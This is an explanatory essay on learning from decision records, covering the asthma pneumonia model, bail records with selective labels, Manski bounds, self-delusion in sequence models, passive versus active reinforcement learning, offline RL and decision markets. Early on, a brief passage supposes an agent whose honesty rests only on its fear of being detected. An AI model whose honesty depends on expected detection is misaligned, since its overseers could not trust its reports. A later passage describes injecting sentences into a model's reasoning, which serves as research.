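Halpern and colleagues mainly study how people revise their beliefs about cause and effect after seeing something they thought impossible. In their model, an agent has fallback beliefs that it adopts only if the evidence has zero probability under its current ones. They illustrate this with a colonial governor in India who offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. But people breed cobras for the money, many of the snakes escape, and his payoff is −5. His beliefs had given this outcome zero probability, so he adopts his fallback beliefs and withdraws the bounty.

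Halpern and colleagues contrast the governor with an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn because it believes the sun wouldn't rise otherwise. The sun rises every morning, as the tribe expects, so it never revises its belief. The governor's mistake led him to take the action that exposed it, but the tribe's mistake keeps it from skipping the ritual and seeing the sun rise anyway. Similarly, an agent that is honest because it overestimates the risk of detection doesn't attempt the deception that could show its estimate is too high.

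The overconfident agent is more like the governor, because it keeps taking the action that should expose its error. Fallback beliefs still wouldn't help it, because they apply only when something happens that the agent had given zero probability. If it puts the chance of detection at 10 per cent, it gives ten detections in a row a probability of one in ten billion. To correct its error, the agent would have to doubt all its hypotheses when they fit the evidence very poorly. Esponda and Pouzo leave this possibility out of their framework, although they note that other researchers have begun to study it.

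Halpern and colleagues consider an agent that suspects its beliefs are incomplete. It gives each action a probability of producing something unforeseen and puts a value on such a discovery. They find that this agent takes unpromising actions for the sake of discovery only when it expects poor results from its familiar options. The tribe expects a good day after every ritual, so it might not skip one even if it had this kind of doubt.

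## Hospital and bail records: predicting the results of decisions nobody made

The tribe that never skips its ritual never sees what would happen without it. A program that learns from records of other people's decisions can have the same gap in its evidence. Doctors chose which patients to treat intensively and judges chose which defendants to release, and the records contain only the outcomes of those choices. Predictions can fit the records perfectly and still mislead anyone who uses them to decide differently.

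### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Gregory Cooper and colleagues published a comparison of the methods in 1997. One method produced readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

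Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pneumonia patients with asthma in the data did die less often than the average patient. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment more than offset the added risk. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

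Suppose (the figures are invented) that 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die when they get intensive care, and that 30 per cent would die if doctors sent them home. A model that predicts 5 per cent is right about what happens under existing practice. But a doctor considering sending a patient home needs to know the chance of death if the patient goes home, and 5 per cent is far too low an estimate of that.

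Researchers usually check a model with a held-out test, in which they train it on some of the records and score its predictions on the rest. Caruana and colleagues used 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86 per cent died. They trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The test can't reveal the problem with asthma, because the asthmatic patients in both groups had received the same intensive care. It would even give the misleading figure a better score. With the invented numbers, a model that predicts 5 per cent has a log loss of about 0.29 bits per asthmatic patient, compared with 0.58 for one that predicts 30 per cent.

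The most accurate models in the 1990s were neural networks. On one dataset, they ranked a random patient who died as a greater risk than a random patient who survived 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each characteristic a weight. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but anyone could see the weight it gave asthma and change it. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too, and they couldn't tell what else the networks might have learned.

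That worry was reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model that graphs the effect of each characteristic separately, and it was slightly more accurate than logistic regression on the same patients. It again associated asthma with lower risk. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, perhaps because patients with those conditions also get earlier and more aggressive care. According to Caruana's talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, nobody noticed the chest pain pattern in the 1990s because the rule-learning method used then had found no rule about it.

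Doctors' decisions also affected the data in less obvious ways. The new model predicted a lower risk for patients who hadn't had a blood urea nitrogen test, which can reveal kidney trouble, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. If a hospital stopped ordering it to save money, the model would wrongly treat the untested patients as safer.

Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The new figure then comes from medical knowledge, because it can't be estimated from the records and randomising patients' care to find out would usually be unethical. Caruana (2022) considers the original model good for health insurers, but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

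In the example, if a hospital used the unrepaired model to send asthmatic patients home, deaths among them would rise from 50 to 300 per thousand. The new records would reveal the error, much as the cobras revealed the governor's. If a model instead overestimated the danger of sending a group of patients home, the hospital would keep admitting them, and the error could last much longer.

### Defendants with no recorded outcome

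A judge in a bail hearing decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based on what the judge thinks the defendant would do if released. The records show which released defendants went on to commit crimes, but not what jailed defendants would have done. Computer scientists call this the *selective labels* problem, where a "label" is the outcome that a model learns to predict. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points out that medical researchers have long studied a similar problem called *verification bias*. It arises when doctors give the definitive test for a disease to only some patients, then use those patients to judge how accurate a cheaper test is.

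The released defendants are not a random sample. A judge might notice that one defendant has family in court and another defendant is drunk, although neither fact is in the file. If judges use such clues well, the people they jail are more dangerous than the people they release with identical files. An algorithm that learns only from the released defendants will then underestimate the risk of releasing the others.

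Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, dealt with this partly by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random, while some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each get 100 cases:

- The lenient judge releases 80 defendants, and 20 of them reoffend.
- The strict judge releases 60 defendants, and 12 of them reoffend.

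An algorithm now ranks the 80 defendants the lenient judge released by their predicted risk, and the 20 riskiest would be jailed as well. That would leave 60 people free, the same number as under the strict judge, and the records show what each of them did. If 8 of them reoffended, the algorithm would have prevented four more crimes than the strict judge without jailing more people.

Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without changing the share of defendants jailed, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. They also checked whether judges might have other goals, such as preventing violent crime or avoiding racial inequity. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

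The comparison between judges depends on their caseloads being alike, which random assignment makes plausible. The comparison also favors the algorithm, because the lenient judge has already jailed 20 people, perhaps using clues that aren't in the files. If lenient judges are especially good at choosing whom to jail first, some of the algorithm's apparent skill comes from their choices.

The comparison can only test a policy of jailing *more* people than the lenient judge does. Cutting the jail population by 41.9 per cent would mean releasing people whom judges had jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done. Any estimate of their behaviour has to rely on released defendants who look similar in the data, so the evidence for the 41.9 per cent figure is weaker.

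### What the records imply without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to calculate how much such records show on their own. Suppose judges release 60 per cent of defendants and 20 per cent of those reoffend, which is 0.6 × 20 = 12 per cent of all defendants. If judges had released everyone, anywhere from none to all of the other 40 per cent could have reoffended, so the overall reoffending rate would have been between 12 per cent and 12 + 40 = 52 per cent.

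These limits are called *Manski bounds* or worst-case bounds. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that the width of the interval is always the share of missing outcomes. More records of the same kind don't make it narrower. A million cases would give very precise estimates of the 60 and 20 per cent figures, but the gap between them would still be 40 points.

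To narrow the interval, we have to assume something about the people in jail.

| Assumption about the jailed defendants | Reoffending rate if judges had released everyone |
|---|---|
| None | 12% to 52% |
| At least as likely to reoffend as those released | 20% to 52% |
| Between one and two times as likely | 20% to 28% |
| Exactly as likely | 20% |

The last assumption gives a single answer but is the hardest to believe, because it implies that judges cannot tell who is dangerous. Manski calls this trade-off decreasing credibility, since stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible.

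A milder assumption is that jailed and released defendants with the same file are equally risky. Researchers can then estimate the missing outcomes from similar released defendants, or give more weight to released defendants of a kind that judges usually jail. But this works only if judges release at least some defendants of every kind. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers under these two conditions, but only a range when judges may see more than the file contains.

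Random assignment narrows the interval without any assumption about what judges notice. The strict judge in the earlier example released 60 per cent of defendants, of whom 20 per cent reoffended, giving an interval from 12 to 52 per cent. The lenient judge released 80 per cent, of whom 25 per cent reoffended, giving an interval from 20 to 40 per cent. If the two caseloads are alike, both intervals must contain the same true rate, so it lies between 20 and 40 per cent. With more judges, the interval runs from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper limit.

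Comparing the two judges also tests the assumption that jailed defendants are exactly as risky as released ones. That assumption implies an overall rate of 20 per cent for the strict judge's cases and 25 per cent for the lenient judge's. If the caseloads are alike, these rates can't both be right, so the assumption must be wrong for at least one judge. The data could also show that cases weren't assigned randomly. If two judges' intervals didn't overlap, and there were enough cases to rule out chance, their caseloads must have been different.

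The same arithmetic shows how little anyone can learn from the pneumonia records about sending asthmatic patients home. Suppose hospitals admitted 95 per cent of these patients, and a fifth of those they sent home died. If hospitals had sent them all home, the death rate would have been between 1 and 96 per cent. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) uses this kind of formula to study hospital deaths, with a separate interval for each type of patient.

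Such wide intervals have discouraged people from using the method. The statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953 but gave them up because the results were often so conservative, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). When researchers compare two treatments this way, the interval for the difference often includes zero, so they can't tell which treatment is better. Still, a wide interval is useful if it stops someone from treating a guess about the missing cases as a finding.

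Another option is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery can be observed. It scores predictions against the real outcome where that is certain, and against experts' guesses where it isn't. The experts can draw on medical knowledge that isn't in the records, but nobody can check their guesses against what would have happened to those patients. If the experts share the beliefs that guided the original treatment, their guesses may just repeat those beliefs.

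### When the model controls its own records

Once a court or bank starts using a model to make decisions, those decisions determine which outcomes the model can later learn from. The hot stove effect then applies to whole groups of people, because a court that jails everyone in a group gets no evidence that the model overestimated their risk.

Retraining the model on the people it accepted won't necessarily help. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), every model within a certain range accepts only one type of person, all with the same outcome, so the new data contain nothing about anyone else.

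*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the same problem in a proposed AI agent. One component of the agent scores possible actions and blocks any with a low score. If it scores a good action too low, the agent never takes that action, so the score is never corrected. Choosing more randomly among the actions that pass doesn't help, because the blocked ones still can't be chosen. The paper proposes giving every action at least a small chance of being carried out.

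A court could do something similar by releasing a random tenth of the people it would otherwise jail. Their outcomes would be a fair sample of the missing ones, so nobody would need to assume anything about what judges notice. But the court would be knowingly releasing people it considered dangerous, and the public would suffer from any crimes they committed.

### A model that mistakes its own choices for evidence

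The models discussed so far predict outcomes for people to use. A *sequence model*, such as a language model, learns to predict whatever comes next in a record, including the next decision. It can therefore also act, by predicting what an expert would do and doing it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can go wrong even if the model predicts the expert perfectly.

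The simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize inside and one with a frog. An expert is told where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from many records of these games, but the records don't include what the expert was told. The model correctly predicts that the expert is equally likely to open either box, and that whichever box she opens will contain the prize.

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It gives each box a probability of one half, so it picks at random and gets box 1. In every record it learned from, the prize was in box 1 whenever box 1 was chosen, so the model now predicts a win with certainty, although the true chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*, because the model treats its own guess as if an informed expert had made it.

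The expert's knowledge is a *confounder*, something that affects both the choice and the outcome. Judges' private clues play the same role in bail records. When a judge releases someone, that is a sign that the judge saw something reassuring. A model that ignores this will predict too little crime when an algorithm releases the same person using only the file.

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the model's own actions as *interventions*, which they write as do(a). Let θ be the unknown fact, such as where the prize is, and let a be the action and o the observation that follows. The two ways of updating beliefs are

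treating the action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

treating it as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

(The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".) The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would choose a. The commuter's choices cancelled out of her odds because she had no inside knowledge of the roads, but the expert's choices don't cancel because she knows where the prize is. A model that chooses without knowing θ has to leave the factor out.

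The error gets worse when the model acts repeatedly. In a second example, the best of five slot machines pays out on 75 per cent of pulls and the others on 25 per cent. An expert who knows which machine is best chooses it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. Suppose a model imitating this expert pulls machine 3. The table shows how this affects the model's odds that machine 3, rather than another given machine, is the best.

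| Result of pulling machine 3 | Model treats its choice as evidence | Model treats its choice as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | Odds multiplied by 18 | Odds multiplied by 3 |
| Blank | Odds multiplied by 2 | Odds divided by 3 |

A blank should count against machine 3, and the deluded model does divide its odds in the machine's favour by 3 when it sees one. But it also multiplies those odds by 6 just for having chosen the machine, so each play that ends in a blank doubles them. Ten blanks in a row would move the model from even odds to 1,024 to 1 in the machine's favour. The slot-machine player who left too early had too little evidence about the better machine, whereas this model treats its own choice of a machine as evidence for that machine.

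Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times, for 20 rounds each. One of the models that treated its choices as evidence pulled machine 3, a poor one, in 19 rounds and won only five times. Another mostly pulled a different poor machine, and the third happened to settle on the best. All three models that treated their choices as interventions, which amounts to Thompson sampling, tried several machines and ended up mostly pulling the best one.

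### Language models reading their own words

A language model's actions are the words it writes, and it learns from text by people who often knew things the text doesn't mention. When it continues from a sentence it wrote, it may treat that sentence as though a knowledgeable person had written it. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined fast-food chatbot that says the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that it is tacos, and then goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. They also warn that a model whose output ends up in its later training data will learn to confirm its own mistakes.

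How much this matters depends on what else the model observes. If the prize box were transparent, the model would have the same information as the expert, and both ways of updating would give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm where the observations are informative, and more where they are ambiguous and the model can't collect new ones.

In an experiment in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers stopped a language model partway through reasoning about its next move on a grid. They added a sentence to its reasoning claiming that, on a second look, its second-choice move was the correct one. When the model had given its first choice a probability below 70 per cent, it switched to the suggested move every time. Even when that probability was at least 95 per cent, it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases. Tests with neutral sentences of a similar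 form suggested that the model switched mainly because of the claim's content, not merely because text had been added.

This is only indirect evidence for the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe. The researchers, not the model, wrote the added sentence, and the experiment didn't involve an expert with hidden knowledge. Relying on earlier reasoning is also sensible when that reasoning contains a correct calculation. The result does show that a bare assertion can have much the same effect as actually checking again.

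### Why recorded demonstrations are not enough

Treating actions as interventions requires knowing what causes what. If someone put the prize in the chosen box *after* the model chose, the choice would determine where the prize was, and a prediction that the prize was in that box would be correct. The records of winning games could look the same whether the prize was placed before or after the choice.

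Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called *counterfactual teaching*, which needs an expert present during training. The model predicts which box the expert would open, then opens one itself. Suppose it opens box 2 and finds the frog. The expert, who knew the prize was in box 1, then reveals that she would have opened box 1, and the model's score depends on the probability it gave to that choice. Over many games, the model finds a frog about half the time when it guesses, so it learns that its own guesses are not evidence of where the prize is.

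If the trainers have only recorded games, this method fails the first time the model and the expert choose differently. If the expert opened box 1 in the record and the model opens box 2, the record doesn't show what would happen next. The trainers can't continue from another record in which the expert opened box 2, because she probably chose it knowing the prize was there. Even a collection of records containing every possible sequence of choices and results would have this problem. Ortega and colleagues conclude that the trainers would have to add assumptions about what the expert knew. In 2021, they considered it an open problem how to build such assumptions into this kind of training.

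## Two learners with the same data: one acts, the other only watches

A learner that has only recorded games can't try out its own ideas. Measuring how much this matters requires two learners that get identical data and differ only in which one chooses the actions. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney built such a pair in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They took the idea from a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein. Held and Hein coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they moved, and only that one developed adequate vision.

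### The tandem experiment

Ostrovski and colleagues call their set-up "tandem" learning, after the bicycle on which both riders take the same route but only the front one steers. The learners are two neural networks with the same design and learning rule but different random starting weights. One of them, the active network, plays an Atari video game for 200 million steps, and both train on recordings of its play, in the same batches and the same order. After every million steps, the researchers score each network by having it play on its own, and neither network learns from these test games.

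The passive network generally failed to learn to play well from data that had been enough to teach the active one. This happened across 57 Atari games, and also in other tasks and with other learner designs. After 100 million steps, the two networks gave the highest value to different actions in more than 75 per cent of situations, averaged over the 57 games. Their value estimates tended to be similar for the actions the active network usually took, and differed more for the rest. In about 12 games, the passive network greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and the error grew with training.

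The researchers studied four games more closely: Breakout, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Pong was the easiest for the passive network, probably because it has only three actions and a wrong one often does no lasting harm.

### How an overestimate spreads

Both networks used a form of *Q-learning*. For each state s (the situation the learner is in) and each action a, a Q-learner estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward it will get if it takes a now and the best actions afterwards. When it sees action a lead to a reward r and a new state s′, it moves its estimate towards

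r + γ × (the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

where γ is the discount factor, the value now of a reward of 1 received one step later. The reward comes from the data, but the second term is the learner's own estimate of the best next action. That action may be one it has never seen anyone take.

Suppose a learner starts in a hall. It can stop there for a reward of 5, or go on into a room for no immediate reward. In the room, turning left gives a reward of 2 and turning right gives nothing, and either turn ends the game. The discount factor is 0.9. The records contain every move except turning right, to which the network happens to assign a value of 10.

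If the recorded data never include the action "right", a table with a separate entry for each action leaves that entry at its starting value. A neural network calculates all its estimates from shared weights, so training on the recorded actions also changes its estimate for "right", and the data contain no examples that could correct it.

The network then values going on at 0.9 × 10 = 9, more than the 5 it would get for stopping. The overestimate of an action nobody took has now spread to an action that is in the records.

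| Action | True value | Watching learner, after any number of passes through the records | Acting learner, after two games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall: stop | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hall: go on | 1.8 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Room: left | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Room: right | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A learner that acts on these estimates goes on, turns right and gets nothing. Because the rewards are certain, it replaces its old estimate for "right" with 0. In the second game it goes on again, but the best estimate in the room is now 2, so its estimate for going on falls to 1.8. From the third game on, it stops in the hall and collects 5. The watching learner recalculates 9 for going on with every pass through the records, so when it is allowed to play, it goes on, turns right and earns nothing.

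The maximum makes such errors likely even if the network is as likely to guess too low as too high. Suppose four untried actions are all worth 0, and each estimate is either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal chances. At least one is too high 15 times out of 16, and the maximum picks it. (An estimate that is too low doesn't spread in this way, although even an acting learner may never correct it, as the slot-machine player who left too early shows.)

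In the tandem experiment, the passive network trains on the active network's failures, but those failures correct the active network's overestimates. The passive network started from different weights and may overestimate other actions, which the active network's own estimates don't lead it to try.

### What the control experiments showed

The spread of overestimates explains only part of the gap. Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network towards targets calculated from the active network's estimates, so that both received the same sequence of targets. The passive network stopped overestimating but played only slightly better. They conclude that learning from one's own estimates amplifies the problem but doesn't cause it.

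They also tested whether the different starting weights caused the passive learner's poor play. They trained one network normally, then copied it so that both had the same weights. The original was frozen and kept playing, while the copy trained on its games. The copy played well at first, but its play soon collapsed in all but the easiest games.

The most revealing version also removed the maximum. The copy learned only to predict the total reward that followed each recorded action, as in ordinary prediction from examples. Its predictions for the recorded play became accurate, but its play collapsed just as badly when it used them to choose actions. In the hall example, such a learner would correctly value going on at 1.8, because the records show only left turns in the room, but it would still turn right if it reached the room itself.

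Other tests point to the missing actions:

- When the active network took more random actions, the passive one did better relative to it. Randomness in the game itself made little difference, since it added no new actions to the data.
- When the passive network learned to copy the active network's estimates for *all* actions, including those it hadn't taken, the gap shrank greatly and in some games closed.
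- When it trained more on the same data, it did worse.
- When it shared all but the last layer with the active network, it played equally well, presumably because it had less freedom to extrapolate in its own way.

Finally, the researchers let the passive network play too, and mixed its own games into its training data. The gap shrank substantially when these games made up 10 to 20 per cent of the data, and disappeared when they made up half.

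Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that this kind of learning is unstable on almost any fixed dataset. Agarwal and colleagues had earlier got strong results from fixed recordings of Atari games. However, they used all 200 million steps of a training run, while the tandem networks drew on only the latest million. Giving the passive network a longer record mostly delayed its decline. The conjecture therefore seems most likely to hold for data that contain few alternatives to the usual action.

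*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) repeated the set-up and found that the passive network's internal representation had a lower *rank*, meaning it used fewer independent features to tell situations apart. This fits the idea that the network generalises too broadly, though it doesn't show whether the lower rank or the broad generalisation comes first.

### Predicting the next step

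A learner could avoid taking a maximum over actions, as Q-learning does, by predicting only what happens next. It would learn from the hall and room records that turning left gives a reward of 2. Nobody would score its guesses about turning right, and those guesses wouldn't affect its other predictions. Two networks that start with different weights and learn to predict the same data usually end up about equally accurate on similar data.

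The problem reappears when a program uses these predictions to choose actions. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tandem experiment with DreamerV3, a program that learns a *world model*, which predicts the next observation and reward after each action. The program develops its policy by practising inside this model. If the model wrongly predicts a high reward somewhere, the policy learns to go there. An active learner then goes there and collects data that correct the model, while a passive learner keeps practising with the wrong prediction.

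In a simple maze, only the active learner reached the goal. The typical position on its final route had appeared 650 times in the training data, compared with 37 times on the route of the passive learner that saw the same data in the same order. The passive learner's policy had led it into places that its model had little data on, where bad predictions produced bad actions that took it further astray.

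The same decline was common across 31 tasks involving movement, object handling and simple games. It often persisted even when the passive learner used an exact copy of the active learner's world model throughout training. A world model that works well for one policy can therefore be inadequate for another.

The passive learner's performance depended more on which data it received than on how well the recorded player had performed. Training it only on the later, more skilful half of the active learner's records made it perform worse, because a skilled player's records rarely include what happens after a mistake. Data from a player that sought out surprises helped, although on hard tasks a player that only sought surprises collected too much irrelevant data. Letting the passive learner collect about 10 per cent of the data itself restored its performance. When Chen and colleagues let it collect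 data only after its model's predictions had become unusually poor, an average of 5.67 per cent was enough. But they had to run the policy in the real task to detect those poor predictions, and they leave a test that needs only the records to future research.

### Three ways to treat an unrecorded action

Sometimes even a few trials are too dangerous or expensive. *Offline reinforcement learning* means trying to learn a good policy from a fixed set of records, without acting during training. Its methods differ mainly in how they treat actions the records don't contain.

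Suppose five networks learn from the records of the hall and the room. They agree about every recorded action, but value turning right at 10, 5, 0, −5 and −10.

The simplest remedy is to stay near the recorded actions. The learner then considers only turning left in the room, values going on at 1.8, and correctly stops in the hall. This remedy assumes that the records already contain good enough actions. If turning right actually gave a reward of 10, going on would be worth 9, and the learner would get 4 less than it could in every game without finding out.

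A second group of methods deliberately gives unseen actions low values. In one version, the learner plans for the worst case, as the infra-Bayesian agent did, so it values turning right at −10. In another, it subtracts a penalty for the networks' disagreement. Their predictions for turning right average 0 with a standard deviation of about 7, so a penalty of one standard deviation lowers the value to about −7. The learner again stops in the hall. Both versions rest on the assumption that a missed opportunity does less harm than a bad surprise. The penalty also relies on the networks disagreeing wherever they are likely to be wrong, since it would be zero if they all made the same mistake.

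Bayesian methods instead average over the possible models and let the learner change its behaviour once it starts acting. If each of the five values is equally likely, trying "right" once earns an average of 5 less than stopping, which has a reward of 5. But there is a one in five chance of gaining 4 in every later game, so the trial is worthwhile if the learner expects at least seven more games after it (ignoring discounting between games). This assumes that the weights on the models are reasonable and that the learner can keep playing after a bad result, which might not be true if turning right led to a trap.

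*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) compares pessimism with the Bayesian approach on a two-armed bandit. All the data came from one arm, which gave a reward half the time, and the learners then had 100 pulls. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the pessimistic learner never tried the other arm. The Bayesian learner tried it briefly before settling on whichever arm seemed better. It did slightly worse than the pessimistic learner when the unseen arm was poor, and much better when it was good.

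In larger problems, dropping pessimism brings back overestimation. Ni and colleagues reduce it by predicting many steps ahead with a learned model before relying on an estimate of all later rewards. If γ is 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 95 per cent after five steps, but less than 1 per cent after 512. Long predictions also accumulate errors, so the program stops them when its models' outputs differ too much. Over 33 datasets, it performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and set new records on seven. It did best where the recorded play was poor, the condition in which pessimism sacrifices the most performance.

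In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that a learner that will keep learning after deployment should treat unseen actions as uncertain rather than bad. If initial training nearly rules out an action, later experience may never restore it. They accept that some pessimism may still be necessary and list overestimation as an unsolved problem.

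### Choosing the settings without a trial

Each of these methods has settings that someone must choose, such as the size of the penalty for uncertainty. Choosing them by training many policies and seeing which works best in the real task uses the trials that offline learning is meant to avoid. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) found that earlier methods often relied on many such trials without reporting them, and they propose a test procedure that counts them. The number of trials can change which method looks best. In one comparison in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021), the ranking of two methods reversed once researchers could try eight policies.

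One way to avoid trials is to trust the learner's own estimates. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) uses past bus journeys to learn when to hold buses back so that they stay evenly spaced, and it selects settings by the learner's average estimate of its own policy's value. But overestimation inflates this average. In the hall, the method would select the learner that predicts 9 and earns nothing over one that predicts 5 and earns 5.

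Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a more careful check. They train several models of the environment and add the error of the models' average prediction to the amount by which the models disagree. They prove that if this total is low in the situations that any policy might reach, the resulting policy is close to the best possible one. They can measure the prediction error only on the recorded data, so a low figure is reassuring only if the records cover the situations the new policy will meet. They acknowledge that estimates are unavoidably biased where coverage is limited, and they look for growing disagreement among the models as a warning.

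With data collected to cover many situations, the method predicted real performance much better than an established alternative. In two simulated robot tasks, its average errors were 120 and 70 points, compared with 470 and 550 for the alternative. The method was also used to choose settings for other offline methods. Its predictions had a strong and statistically significant correlation with real performance in 18 of 28 tests, and were less dependable in the other ten.

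Other recent work assumes that the learner will later get some real experience. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) learns a model from records and uses it only to choose settings for an agent. The agent then learns by acting, so it can still correct its own value estimates. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with several policies trained on records and divides a small number of real trials between comparing them and improving them. Choosing which policies to pursue as results came in made better use of those trials than committing to one policy at the start or dividing the trials equally.

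## Decision markets: bets on the option that is not chosen

An offline learner has to estimate the results of actions missing from its data. An organisation choosing between options can instead pay better-informed people for accurate predictions. But it will see the result of only the option it picks, so it can't check their predictions about the others.

### Betting on both options

In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*. For each option, people trade contracts on what will happen if the organisation chooses it. The organisation picks the option with the best price, then cancels the bets on the others and returns the money. His page *Futarchy* calls these "called-off bets". Hanson calls government by such markets *futarchy*. Voters would define national welfare, and traders would estimate it with and without each proposed policy. Ordinary betting markets forecast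 well, which is one reason for optimism about decision markets. Hanson notes that betting markets consistently beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales.

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager who can hire developer A or developer B. Suppose a contract on A costs 60 cents. If the manager hires A, the contract pays $1 if A finishes on time and nothing otherwise. If the manager hires B, buyers get their 60 cents back. Contracts on B cost 80 cents, so the manager hires B.

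Suppose one trader knows that A has a 90 per cent chance of finishing on time. In an ordinary market, she would earn an average of 30 cents on each contract she bought at 60. Here, if she has only enough money to push A's price up to 75 cents, the manager still hires B and refunds her, so she gains nothing and the traders who underpriced A lose nothing. She can profit from what she knows only if A's price ends above B's.

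### Proper scoring rules

Traders can also gain by lying, and how much they gain depends on how the organiser pays them. A *scoring rule* scores a forecast based on its probability and the actual outcome. The rule is *proper* if reporting your real belief always gives you the highest expected score, and *strictly proper* if any other report gives you a lower one.

One strictly proper scoring rule is 1 minus the squared error, where the error is the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for on time, 0 for late). The table shows the scores of a forecaster who believes the chance of finishing on time is 70 per cent.

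| Report | Score if on time | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

Reporting p when you believe q lowers your expected score by (q − p)². If the score were instead the probability you gave to the actual outcome, the rule would not be proper, because exaggerating could raise your expected score. A forecaster who believed an outcome was 70 per cent likely would expect 0.58 for reporting 70 per cent and 0.70 for reporting 100 per cent.

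Hanson turned scoring rules into markets by paying each trader the score of their prediction minus the score of the one it replaced. The scores of the intermediate predictions cancel when these payments are added up, so the organiser pays a total of the last prediction's score minus the first's, however many people trade.

Suppose the manager pays $1,000 per point of score. The market puts A at 60 per cent and B at 80, and the last trader believes that the right figures are 70 and 80. If he honestly raises A to 70, the manager hires B and the trader earns nothing, because he improved only the prediction for A, which is never scored. If he also lowers B to 65, the manager hires A and the trader earns an average of 1,000 × 0.1² = $10. His false report about B costs him nothing because it is never scored. The manager has then hired a developer with a 70 per cent chance of finishing on time instead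 of one with an 80 per cent chance.

### Why no scoring rule can fix this

The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can make honest reporting the best strategy in a decision market that always picks the option that looks best. They also showed that a decision-maker with a single adviser can at least get an honest answer about which option is best. Chen and colleagues extended the impossibility result to every market that ever gives an option zero chance of being chosen.

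Their proof compares two traders who agree about everything except an option that the organiser is certain to reject. No outcome will test that disagreement, so both traders expect the same payment from any given report. If honesty were strictly best for each of them, the first trader would expect her own report to pay more than the second's, and the second would expect the opposite. This is impossible, because they expect the same payments. For the same reason, the commuter's bridge crossings could not separate her two hypotheses about the tunnel.

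### Paying twenty times as much, one time in twenty

The solution is to give every option a nonzero chance of being picked and divide each payment by the probability of the option that was picked. If d is the probability of picking an option and s is the score for it, the trader's expected payment for that option is d × (s/d) = s. Because d cancels, he can't gain by changing which option the organiser is likely to pick. Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*, and the reweighting of bail records is another use of it.

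Suppose the manager rolls dice to choose, with a 95 per cent chance of hiring the more promising developer and a 5 per cent chance of hiring the other. The market multiplies payments for the less likely developer by 20. The table shows what the honest trader earns by moving the market's estimate for A from 60 to 70 per cent.

| | Manager certain to hire A | Manager hires A 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
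| If A is hired and finishes on time | gains $70 | gains $1,400 |
| If A is hired and finishes late | loses $130 | loses $2,600 |
| If B is hired | – | $0 |
| Average | gains $10 | gains $10 |
| Standard deviation | $92 | $412 |

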